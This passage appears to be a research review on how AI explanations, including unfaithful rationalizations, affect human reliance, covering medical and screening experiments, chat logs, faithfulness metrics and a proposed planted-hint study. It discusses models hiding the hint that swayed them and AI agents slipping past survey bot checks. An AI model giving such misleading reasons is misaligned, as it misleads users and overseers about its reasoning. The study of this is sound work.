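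Lane and colleagues describe GPT-4's reasons as plausible narratives rather than insights into how it reached its recommendations. The recommendations also depended on a cut-off that was unlikely to appear in the reasons. GPT-4 estimated the chance that an application met each criterion, and the researchers counted anything below 75% as a fail because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the applications. An application could therefore fail on a criterion that GPT-4 gave it a 70% chance of meeting.

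Only 72 of the 228 screeners were experts, meaning staff, judges or others connected with MIT Solve. The other 156 were mostly students, including 113 business undergraduates. The reasons affected both groups similarly, so familiarity with this kind of screening did not make people noticeably harder to persuade.

### Whether the reasons improved the screening

The researchers have published several analyses of this experiment, which reach different conclusions about quality. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that people screened better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the AI gave reasons, and that adding reasons brought no further improvement. It also reports that people were 19% more likely to agree with the AI when they had its help. This appears to mean 19 percentage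 points, since agreement rose from 54% to 73% when the AI gave recommendations without reasons.

The latest version is less favourable to the reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its conclusion that recommendations improve decisions only when given without reasons. The latest version also concludes that the reasons "substantially" increased the number of good proposals that people wrongly rejected. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology company Okoone, four experts judged which proposals deserved to advance, and the reasons also reduced the number of weak proposals that people let through. Neither account gives the size of these changes.

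All of these analyses use the same experiment, so the less favourable conclusion must come from a change in how the researchers scored or analysed the decisions. The 2025 and 2026 versions both report that adding reasons to a recommendation did not improve the screening. But "quality" here means agreement with experts, who may also have misjudged which proposals would succeed.

We would expect more wrongful rejections and fewer wrongful passes if the reasons made people more likely to reject proposals in general, without helping them tell good ones from bad. Whether this does harm depends on which mistake is more serious. MIT Solve says in *Did AI Get It Right?* that it wants to guard against wrongly failing applications, and that it is not yet ready to use AI-written reasons in its feedback to applicants.

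The latest version attributes the extra rejections to people accepting persuasive text instead of checking for themselves. Mouse-click records offer some support for this. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on a factual question, people who clicked more often were more likely to overrule it, especially when they could see its reasons. But the researchers did not control how much anyone clicked. Some screeners may have disagreed first and then searched the application for grounds to pass it, in which case the clicking was a result of their decision.

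### Skin diagnoses by lay people

Medical diagnosis allows a clearer test, because each case has a right answer. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In the first, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs of skin showed a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. They judged each photograph once with an AI's prediction and once without it. The AI was wrong about two of the photographs.

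All participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. The table shows how the AI's help changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
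| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Xu and colleagues write these changes as percentages, but they must be percentage points. For the written explanation, weighting the two changes by the number of photographs gives

(10/12) × 13.4 − (2/12) × 21.1 = 7.7

which matches the overall gain. The same check works for the other rows to within about 0.1 points.

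The written explanations were rationalizations, because one model classified the photographs and a second model, GPT-4V, wrote a reason for each prediction without access to how the first had reached it. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so the explanation sounded medically plausible.

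Because there were only two possible answers, changes in accuracy show changes in how often people accepted the AI's advice. The written explanation raised acceptance of right advice (H) by 4.8 points more than the bare prediction did, and acceptance of wrong advice (F) by 6.5 points more. In the researchers' statistical model, the extra harm from wrong advice was 4.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 9.3, so it is fairly certain that the explanation increased the harm, but uncertain by how much.

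These rationalizations still improved people's overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the written explanation does better than the bare prediction when

p × 4.8 > (1 − p) × 6.5

This holds when p is above about 58%, assuming people would respond the same way to a less accurate AI. In the experiment, p was 83%.

People also followed poor explanations. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people did about 12 points better with written explanations than with heat maps, and about 9 points better than with similar images. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, a trade summary, reports that people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that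 their instructions to GPT-4V may have made it sound more confident, which may explain part of the effect.

### Whether physicians resisted wrong advice

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They looked at 12 photographs and typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI, which was right in about 79% of cases, raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. The bare prediction helped most (25.8 points) and the written explanation least (17.7), but the interval for that difference runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 in favour of the explanation.

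When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any kind of explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist wrong advice, but this result is weak evidence for that because the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time and had little accuracy to lose. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, so a test of resistance would need to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

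When the AI's advice was correct, the share of photographs for which physicians listed the correct diagnosis in second or third place rose from about 5% without its help to about 27% with it. Many physicians seem to have kept their own first choice and added the AI's suggestion below it. If they did the same with wrong suggestions, the accuracy of their first diagnosis would not have fallen.

The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students and measured the share of "deferential" participants, meaning those who were right only when the AI was right. By this measure, the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, with a share 6.7 percentage points higher (interval 0.4 to 13.0). But the definition also covers people who ignored the AI and did not know the answer. A physician with an 11.5% chance of correctly diagnosing each photograph unaided would have about a three-in-four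 chance of missing every case the AI got wrong. The students' higher share may therefore reflect less knowledge rather than more trust in the AI.

Heat maps and written explanations also raised the physicians' confidence significantly, while the bare prediction did not, even though it improved their accuracy at least as much. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports a similar rise in confidence among skin specialists. The physicians' extra confidence may have been warranted, since their confidence had a correlation of 0.49 with their accuracy when they saw written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI.

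### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

A third experiment found that long explanations helped specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested 101 US radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis as a brief answer, as a ranked list of five possibilities with a short justification for each, or with a step-by-step explanation.

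Radiologists who read step-by-step explanations were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone (interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more often than those who read brief answers (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists to spot GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 do not support this:

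| Form of the advice | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses with faulty explanations about as often when they read the steps (30.4%) as when they read a brief answer (30.6%). The steps had their largest advantage when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was faulty. Radiologists followed these diagnoses 94.0% of the time with the steps and 81.2% with a brief answer. They may have overlooked the faults or recognised the diagnosis as right despite them. Either way, the steps improved accuracy mainly by increasing agreement with right answers.

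Part of the advantage over brief answers came from GPT-4's accuracy. It diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when it explained its answer step by step and 15 when it answered briefly. This one-patient difference could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point advantage. The advantage remained significant when the researchers adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right (p = .016). When they kept only the patients for whom every form of advice was equally right or wrong, participants' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations and 89.6% with brief answers, and the difference was not significant. However, this check also removed the patients for whom the form of the advice could have mattered most.

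The brief answers, which averaged 63 words, also contained some explanation. The example that Spitzer and colleagues print connects findings on the scans to the diagnosis. The experiment therefore compared short explanations with longer ones of about 190 words. It did not test whether either kind was faithful. In the printed step-by-step example, GPT-4 states the diagnosis before listing the supporting findings, so those steps cannot have produced the diagnosis.

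The list of five did worst when GPT-4 was wrong, and radiologists followed its first choice in 63% to 80% of those cases. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a text that argued both for and against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and so discourages people from thinking of anything not on it. However, GPT-4 made more mistakes in the list format, so the wrong diagnoses also involved different patients than in the other formats.

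### Why explanations helped some groups more than others

The skin and radiology experiments conflict less than they appear to. Written explanations gave lay people their largest overall gain, as step-by-step explanations did for radiologists. The results appear to differ in how people responded to wrong advice, but the radiology experiment measured that imprecisely. GPT-4's step-by-step diagnoses were wrong for only four patients, which gives about 100 decisions. The comparison with brief answers therefore has an interval of about ±13 points, wide enough to include the 6.5-point increase found among lay people.

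The results for physicians and radiologists are harder to reconcile. Compared with a shorter form of advice, written explanations lowered physicians' accuracy by 8.1 points and raised radiologists' accuracy by 7.2. The intervals around these estimates overlap only between 0.3 and 4.4 points, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation for the difference.

One plausible cause is that the radiologists were working in their own specialty. The physicians averaged six years' experience and diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, without the patient's history. The radiologists could also check each step against the case description. If GPT-4 wrote that masses in the liver suggested a spreading cancer, they could confirm that the patient had such masses, and they knew whether the conclusion followed. A lay person can see that a mole is lopsided but cannot tell whether it is lopsided enough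 to suggest cancer.

The same distinction fits the maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where people could see a route cross a wall, and the proposal-screening study, where reasons had their clearest effect on matters of judgment. It also explains why the experts at MIT Solve might respond like students. Expertise helps people reject a bad reason when they know what would make it wrong, but no one can look up whether a new proposal deserves a second reading.

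The AI was similarly accurate across the medical experiments, at 75% to 83% of cases for the formats compared here, so its accuracy does not explain the conflict.

### Before or after the user's own answer

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's prediction. Half of the participants gave a diagnosis without the AI and then a second one with its help. The other half saw the prediction from the start, then answered again after it disappeared. Final accuracy did not differ measurably between the two orders. The estimated gap was 0.5 points for lay people, with an interval of about ±2, and 2.0 points for physicians, with an interval of about ±7.

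Xu and colleagues state that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong. They base this on the share of deferential participants, which was on average 8.4 percentage points higher among lay people who saw the AI first. The difference was not significant for any individual kind of explanation. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, for those who read written explanations. With 153 physicians in eight groups, that is about four people.

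The comparison of final answers is also confounded, because only the people who saw the AI's prediction last could still see it when they gave their final answer. The influence of having it on screen could have cancelled out any lasting influence on the people who saw it first.

Advice may also help less when it comes late. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. If giving an answer first makes people less likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, then asking for the user's answer first would reduce over-reliance but lower accuracy when the AI is much better than the user.

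### Records of ordinary conversations

All of these participants knew they were in a study. To see how people respond to chatbots in ordinary use, Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, taken from two public collections of conversations. In 368,644 of these pairs, the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it.

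Of these 368,644 answers, 31.9% matched a search for appeals to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. A small check suggested that about two thirds of the matches were genuine, which would reduce the share to about 21%, still 16 times the share with a web address. Some links may also be missing from the records, since only 0.5% of the answers from Perplexity, a search service that normally cites its sources, contained one.

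An appeal to authority is a rationalization if the AI did not get its answer from the research it mentions. The records do not reveal how often this happens, but they show that the AI often tells users that evidence exists without linking to it, which makes such claims harder to check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links were the addition that helped people reject wrong answers.

Biswas and Lin used a language model to sort users' replies into three kinds: checking the answer (asking for a source or "Are you sure?"), challenging it (disputing it or offering a correction), and accepting it (carrying on without doing either). Users accepted 71.3% of the answers and checked or challenged the rest. One person reviewed 200 replies labeled as checking and 200 labeled as challenging, and agreed with the model on 89% and 92% of them, respectively. The number of checks and challenges that the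 model missed is unknown.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than help with writing (5.2%). After users questioned one answer, they were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. That association nearly disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, so it mostly reflects differences between conversations, which could include the user's temperament, the subject or the quality of the chatbot's answers.

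The wording of an answer was only weakly related to what the user did next. Users checked and challenged answers slightly more when the answers expressed uncertainty. When reasoning traces were visible, the ratio of challenges to checks was higher in one collection and lower in the other.

None of these associations establishes a cause, because nobody assigned the features of the answers at random. For instance, users checked and challenged answers with a web address more than answers without one. Links might make users more doubtful, but it is at least as likely that chatbots supply links on disputed questions or to users who have already expressed doubt.

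A simple example shows how large such a false effect can be. Suppose that users challenge 40% of answers to hard questions and 10% of answers to easy ones, whether or not they see a reasoning trace. Suppose also that half of the questions are hard, and that traces accompany 80% of the answers to hard questions and 20% of the answers to easy ones. Users will then challenge

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%

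of the answers with traces, and

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

of those without. The traces appear to double the rate of challenges although they have no effect at all. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the opening topic, the length of the answer and the model, among other things, but they had no measure of how hard each question was or whether the answer was right.

Researchers cannot calculate H or F from these records because they don't know which answers were right. A challenge may correct a mistake or reject a good answer. Acceptance is equally ambiguous because a user who carried on may have first confirmed the answer by clicking links or searching elsewhere, which the records do not include. The analysis also leaves out answers that received no reply, so it would miss a user who believed a persuasive wrong answer and closed the window.

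## Faults of these studies and a design that avoids them

Records of ordinary conversations do not show which answers were right or which reasons were rationalizations. An experiment can establish both, but most of the experiments described so far established only which answers were right. Many also used tasks, samples or participants that make their results hard to apply to ordinary users.

### Knowing which explanations are unfaithful

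Researchers cannot directly observe why a model gave an answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes the existing measures of faithfulness as proxies, because there is no gold standard to check them against. These proxies often give conflicting results. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two of them gave opposite results for 48% of the explanations for one set of questions, about as often as two coin tosses differ.

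Measures can disagree even when researchers calculate them perfectly, because they test different claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare two common measures for explanations that pick out the important words in a text. If s is the model's score for its answer, then

sufficiency = s(full text) − s(selected words only)

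comprehensiveness = s(full text) − s(text without the selected words)

A faithful explanation should have a low sufficiency value and a high comprehensiveness value. Suppose a model rates a review as positive because it contains "superb" and "excellent", either of which would be enough. An explanation that highlights only "superb" does well on sufficiency because that word alone keeps the model's score high, but badly on comprehensiveness because deleting it doesn't change the score. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argue that researchers should justify their choice of measure by what the explanation is for.

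A planted hint avoids most of this difficulty, because researchers can remove it and see whether the answer changes. They need to repeat this many times, because a model's answers vary between runs and, as *Thought Branches* (2025) describes, a hint shifts the whole distribution of answers. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They counted an edit as changing the model's behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moved it by at most 15.

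Even a large shift leaves some doubt about whether the hint caused a particular answer. If a model chooses option B in 25 of 30 runs with a hint and in 5 of 30 without it, the hint accounts for at least (25 − 5)/25, or 80%, of the B answers, assuming it never turns the model away from B. The model might have given the other B answers without the hint. A stricter study would keep only questions on which the model never chose B without the hint.

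This method covers only one kind of influence. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that gained 35 points in tests with planted hints but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

Leaving out the hint also doesn't prove that the stated reasons are false, as Zaman and Srivastava objected. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that omitted an influential hint counted as faithful under other tests they applied. Researchers can test a stated reason by editing the question so that the reason no longer holds, while leaving the hint in place. If the model still gives the same answer, it did not need that reason.

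### Texts that differ in more than faithfulness

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely a language model's answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Young notes that Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones. Researchers who compare naturally occurring traces of both kinds could therefore mistake an effect of length for an effect of unfaithfulness.

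Other comparisons are unfair in more obvious ways. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that many studies asked people to choose between the researchers' explanation and a clearly worse one, for instance one with grammatical errors. Differences in correctness can also confound a comparison, as in Danry and colleagues' experiment, where only the deceptive reasons defended wrong verdicts.

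Asking a model to write the faithful version of an explanation is unreliable. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models and found that forcing them to report hints made them report hints that did not exist and made their answers less accurate.

Training a model to disclose hints creates a different problem. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a trained model that argues for "yes", states that it is deferring to the user's opinion, and answers "no". People who read this explanation learn both about the hint and which answer the model's reasoning supported. If they then reject the model's answer, either piece of information could be the cause.

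Researchers are safer writing both versions themselves and changing only one sentence. The version that omits the hint need not look incomplete. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that removing a step from a model's reasoning left people's agreement and trust largely unchanged.

Each participant should see only one version of an explanation, because chatbot users usually see one response. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), false explanations reduced trust when people ranked several responses side by side, but people who saw a single response tended to trust it regardless of the explanation.

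### Error rates and tasks unlike ordinary use

Palod and colleagues deliberately made the AI wrong half the time. They argue that when an AI is nearly perfect, users who trust everything it says are usually right, so every kind of explanation appears to work. Other studies have also used AIs that were often wrong. The models answered 50% to 63% of the questions correctly in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, and 64% to 71% in *Adjust for Trust* (2025).

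Researchers can use H and F, the rates at which people accept right and wrong answers, to recalculate a study's results for a more accurate AI. This assumes that the rates would stay the same, but people may become warier when they notice frequent mistakes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) preregistered the hypotheses that people use an AI less after more errors, and less still when the errors are on easy tasks. If these hypotheses are right, experiments with a 50% error rate understate how readily people accept mistakes from a system that is usually right. Researchers could test this by giving a second group the same eight wrong answers in a set of 80 answers instead of 16. This would be tedious for participants, but it would measure the effect directly.

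A second mismatch concerns what participants can check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only if it lets the user verify the answer, as a route through a maze does. Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of the 29 experimental results they list, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a gain, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence produced the gain even without an explanation.

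This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, and nothing suggests they did so without knowing the results. Their standard of success is also demanding, since an explanation could reduce over-reliance without making the person and the AI together perform better than either alone. They conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to individual decisions, although it may matter for finding faults in a model or predicting how it will behave elsewhere. The planted-hint experiment below can test that conclusion.

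Their argument affects which participants to choose. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who said they knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80% of the time with no explanation, so an explanation could have added little. People who cannot check anything can respond only to how convincing the text is. Many users are between these two groups and could check an answer with some effort.

Skilled people working in their own field can produce very different figures. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates. The teams abandoned a right answer for a wrong AI suggestion in only 1.7% of cases. Palod and colleagues' participants accepted 54.2% of wrong answers when shown no explanation. The two rates have different denominators, and the trivia teams always committed to their own answer first,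 so the gap can't be attributed to skill alone. A study of ordinary users should choose questions that few people can answer from memory but most could check in a minute or two with a document the researchers supply.

### Decisions without a best response

Researchers often conclude that participants relied too much on an AI, even though the participants weren't told enough to know how much reliance was right. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies that found fault with people's decisions. Only ten gave participants in at least one group enough information to work out the best response.

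To do that, a participant must know what they can choose, how the researchers will score each choice, and how likely each outcome is given what they see. Hullman and colleagues use the example of booking a flight that may be delayed:

| Choice | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +0.5 | −1 |
| Don't book | −0.5 | +0.8 |

If q is the probability of a delay, booking is the better choice when

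0.5(1 − q) − q > −0.5(1 − q) + 0.8q

which holds when q is below about 36%. Someone who declines a flight with a 40% chance of delay has therefore chosen well, even if the flight leaves on time. A researcher who counted only outcomes would record a mistake.

The same problem affects studies of over-reliance. If an AI is right two thirds of the time and each correct judgment earns the same amount, people who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will earn the most by accepting everything. Their F would be 100%, even though their choice was rational. Researchers can prevent this by making it costlier to accept a wrong answer.

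Hullman and colleagues also found that researchers sometimes told participants how accurate a model had been in earlier tests, then showed them a selection of answers with a different accuracy. Despite these faults, a randomized comparison between groups can still show that an explanation raised F, but researchers cannot conclude from it that participants decided badly.

### Too few test items, too few people and too many outcomes

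Some explanations are more convincing than others, so a result based on a few of them may not apply to the rest. The standard remedy, explained in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), is to treat the items, like the participants, as a sample from a larger population. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations for medical images, did this and found that accounting for differences between images and between participants significantly improved its statistical models.

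The number of items limits precision however many people take part. If the effect of an explanation varies between items with a standard deviation of τ, the average effect has a standard error of at least

τ / √(number of different items)

Suppose that a rationalization raises acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points on average, with a τ of 15 points. With only eight wrong answers, the standard error is at least 5.3 points, so even a study with a million participants would fail to detect the effect about half the time. With 48 wrong answers, the minimum falls to 2.2 points. Several of the results above come from studies with far fewer wrong answers. Xu and colleagues' AI was wrong about two photographs, and GPT-4's step-by-step diagnoses in the radiology experiment were wrong for four patients.

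The number of participants is often small too. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 per study. Of the purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 or fewer participants, and only six of those mentioned the sample size as a limitation.

The more outcomes a study measures, the more likely it is that at least one will appear to show an effect by chance. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This may be one reason why the user studies surveyed in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) often had inconsistent results across trust, usability, understanding and performance.

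### Participants who guess the purpose

People who guess a study's purpose may behave as they think the researchers want, but this may not affect the results much. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites tests by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 people, in which telling participants the hypothesis did not change the results. Because those tests did not involve AI explanations, researchers should still ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about. *How Participants Respond to Computer Delays* (2024) did this, repeated its analyses taking 79 participants' guesses into account, and reached the same general conclusions. The main analysis should keep everyone, because an explanation might affect who guesses the purpose, and removing those people would then make the groups less comparable.

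Disbelief may be a more serious problem than guessing. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), researchers told 64 people that an AI was adapting the pace of a task, although no such AI existed. Only 27 fully believed it. Studies that use a model's real answers require less deception.

### Participants who use chatbots, and participants who are bots

A participant who pastes the question into a chatbot is no longer judging the explanation. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured how often this happens on Prolific, which supplied participants for many of these experiments. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to the 712,930 submissions those users had made to more than 127,000 studies. Although 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, they had used it for only 1% of all submissions,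 and 5% of the users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

If the chatbot's help makes a participant's judgments independent of the explanation, then

measured effect = (1 − share of judgments made with a chatbot) × (real effect)

If 1% of submissions were assisted, a real effect of 10 points would appear as 9.9. The share may be higher in studies of explanations, because Sehgal and colleagues found more assistance in longer and better-paid tasks, and about half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge or reasoning. They also had no records from other chatbots, so they may have missed some assistance. At a share of 20%, the measured effect would fall to 8 points, and researchers would need over 50% more participants to detect it.

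Warnings and software filters offer limited protection against participants using AI. Sehgal and colleagues could confirm 60 cases in which the instructions prohibited AI and researchers had decided whether to pay. The researchers paid in all 60. Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended answers, but about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short responses.

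An AI agent can also complete a whole study by itself. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents complete the same survey 40 times each. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. A common bot detector flagged two agents on every run and three others on none. A log of pasted text flagged two different agents every time. Open-ended answers separated agents from people best. The cost per survey ranged from electricity alone to $1.81, so automating a study that pays several dollars could be profitable.

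These runs took place in January and February 2026, and newer agents may pass more of the checks. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) notes that models current at the time could pass psychological tests that other researchers had proposed the year before for spotting bots. It is therefore sensible to combine several checks, screen participants by their record in earlier studies, and repeat part of the experiment in person.

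### Answers from outdated models

Experiments take years to publish, while models change within months. Danry and colleagues' 2025 paper used reasons written by GPT-3, and the 2026 radiology study used GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and the mistakes they still make may be harder to notice.

A study's age matters more for findings about how often users meet a kind of text than for findings about how they respond to it. The frequency depends on the current models, while the response to a particular text depends on the text and the reader, whichever model wrote it. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) shows how to check whether older findings about frequency still hold. It reran real users' prompts from an older collection on four more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found a broadly similar distribution of failures across them. *Understanding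 the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025), a review of research at a leading conference on human–computer interaction, advises researchers to consider whether they are studying one model or a common feature of most models, and to limit their claims accordingly.

### A planted-hint experiment

The following design combines these remedies. The researchers add an earlier user's guess to the model's prompt as a hint. A guess is better than a professor's opinion, because people who read that a professor favoured an answer might reasonably accept the answer for that reason.

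The researchers run each question 30 times with the guess and 30 times without it, then select three sets of 48 questions:

| Model's answer with the guess | Model's answer without the guess | Questions each participant sees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Different | 8 |
| Right | Different | 8 |
| Right | The same | 8 |

The guess swayed the model in the first two sets, so the third set stops participants from scoring well on later questions by assuming that the guess always mattered. The model is right about 16 of each participant's 24 questions. Finding enough questions will take some searching, because hints moved the answer to the hinted option in about 29% of attempts in Young's tests, and the second set requires questions that the model usually gets wrong.

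Participants are divided at random into three groups. One group sees only the model's answers. The other two also see an explanation that lists the same points in favour of each answer. When the guess swayed the model, the final sentence depends on the group:

- **Omits the guess:** "These points are what led me to choose B."
- **Admits the guess:** "An earlier user's guess led me to choose B."

Both sentences have nine words. For questions on which the guess made no difference, both groups see the first sentence. Before the experiment, separate readers rate the texts for fluency, and the researchers check that the model still gives its swayed answers after they remove the listed points from the question.

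At the start, the researchers tell every participant that 16 of the 24 answers are right, that some prompts contained another user's guess, and that answers swayed by a guess are right half the time. Participants earn 30 cents for accepting a right answer, lose 60 cents for accepting a wrong one, and gain or lose nothing by rejecting an answer. A starting balance covers likely losses. Their earnings beyond that balance are

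16 × H × $0.30 − 8 × F × $0.60 = $4.80 × (H − F)

A participant who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will therefore earn nothing extra on average, whether they accept every answer or none. Someone who uses the admissions perfectly would reject the 16 swayed answers, accept the other eight, and earn $2.40. The researchers can compare that amount with what people actually gain from the admissions.

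Participants first accept or reject each answer and state their confidence. They can open a document to check it, and the software records whether they do. They learn nothing about their results until the end. In a second round, they see each answer again with the same explanation, if they had one, and say what they think led the model to this answer and whether it would have answered differently without the guess. Asking these questions later prevents them from affecting the decisions, although participants may have forgotten some of their first impressions.

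The researchers should report the predictions separately for swayed and unswayed questions. A text that omits the guess looks the same in both cases, so it cannot help participants tell them apart. But it could make participants expect the same answer every time, and they would then be wrong about the model on the 16 swayed questions.

### What the results would mean

These invented figures for F show how the researchers could interpret the main comparisons:

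| No explanation | Admits the guess | Omits the guess | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 54% | 64% | The rationalization leads people to accept more mistakes |
| 54% | 64% | 64% | Having any explanation leads people to accept more mistakes |
| 54% | 44% | 54% | The admission helps, and the rationalization withholds that help |
| 54% | 54% | 54% | Neither explanation changes how many mistakes people accept |

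The researchers could attribute the first result to a false belief about the model only if the explanation that omitted the guess also changed what people believed. Compared with people who saw no explanation, its readers would have to name the listed points as the cause of the answer more often, and expect the same answer without the guess more often. If the two groups' beliefs did not differ, the listed points may have persuaded people that the answer was right without changing what they thought had produced it.

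The first result has another possible cause. Any text might raise F by 10 points, and the admission might also act as a warning that lowers it by 10. Showing the rationalization would still be worse than showing the truth or nothing, so the practical conclusion would stand. To test this, researchers could add a fourth group that reads a sham explanation of the same length.

They also need to check H. If the rationalization raises H and F equally, participants lose nothing under these payments, but the same change would be harmful where wrong answers are more common or have worse consequences. If F rises more than H, participants' earnings fall.

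People might also believe the false reason without accepting more mistakes. That would give some support to Fok and Weld's view that faithfulness hardly matters for individual decisions. The false belief could still do harm later, for instance if users relied on it to decide when to trust the model with something new.

### How many participants

Suppose that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise in F from 54%, roughly the rate without explanations in Palod and colleagues' study, to 64%. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgments of wrong answers that they need in each group is

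(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.54 × 0.46 + 0.64 × 0.36) / (0.64 − 0.54)² ≈ 375

This treats all judgments as independent, but several judgments by one person carry less information than the same number by different people. If each person judges eight wrong answers and any two of their judgments have a correlation of 0.1, the number of people per group is

375 × [1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1] / 8 ≈ 80

By the same calculation, a study with 25 people per group and four wrong answers each, as in Palod and colleagues' experiment, would detect this rise only about 24% of the time. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) planned for 53 people per group by assuming a "medium" effect, a conventional size that does not depend on the task. A study with 53 people per group and eight wrong answers each would detect the rise about 62% of the time.

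Eighty people are enough only if the explanation has a similar effect on every question. If the effect varies across questions with a τ of 15 points, a study with 48 different wrong answers needs about 125 people per group.

Testing whether F rises by 10 points more than H takes 160 people per group, about twice as many as the basic calculation gives, because the estimate combines the uncertainty in both rates. The number could be as low as 85 if people who readily accept wrong answers accept right ones just as readily, because that tendency then cancels out. Detecting a difference of only 5 points would take four times as many people.

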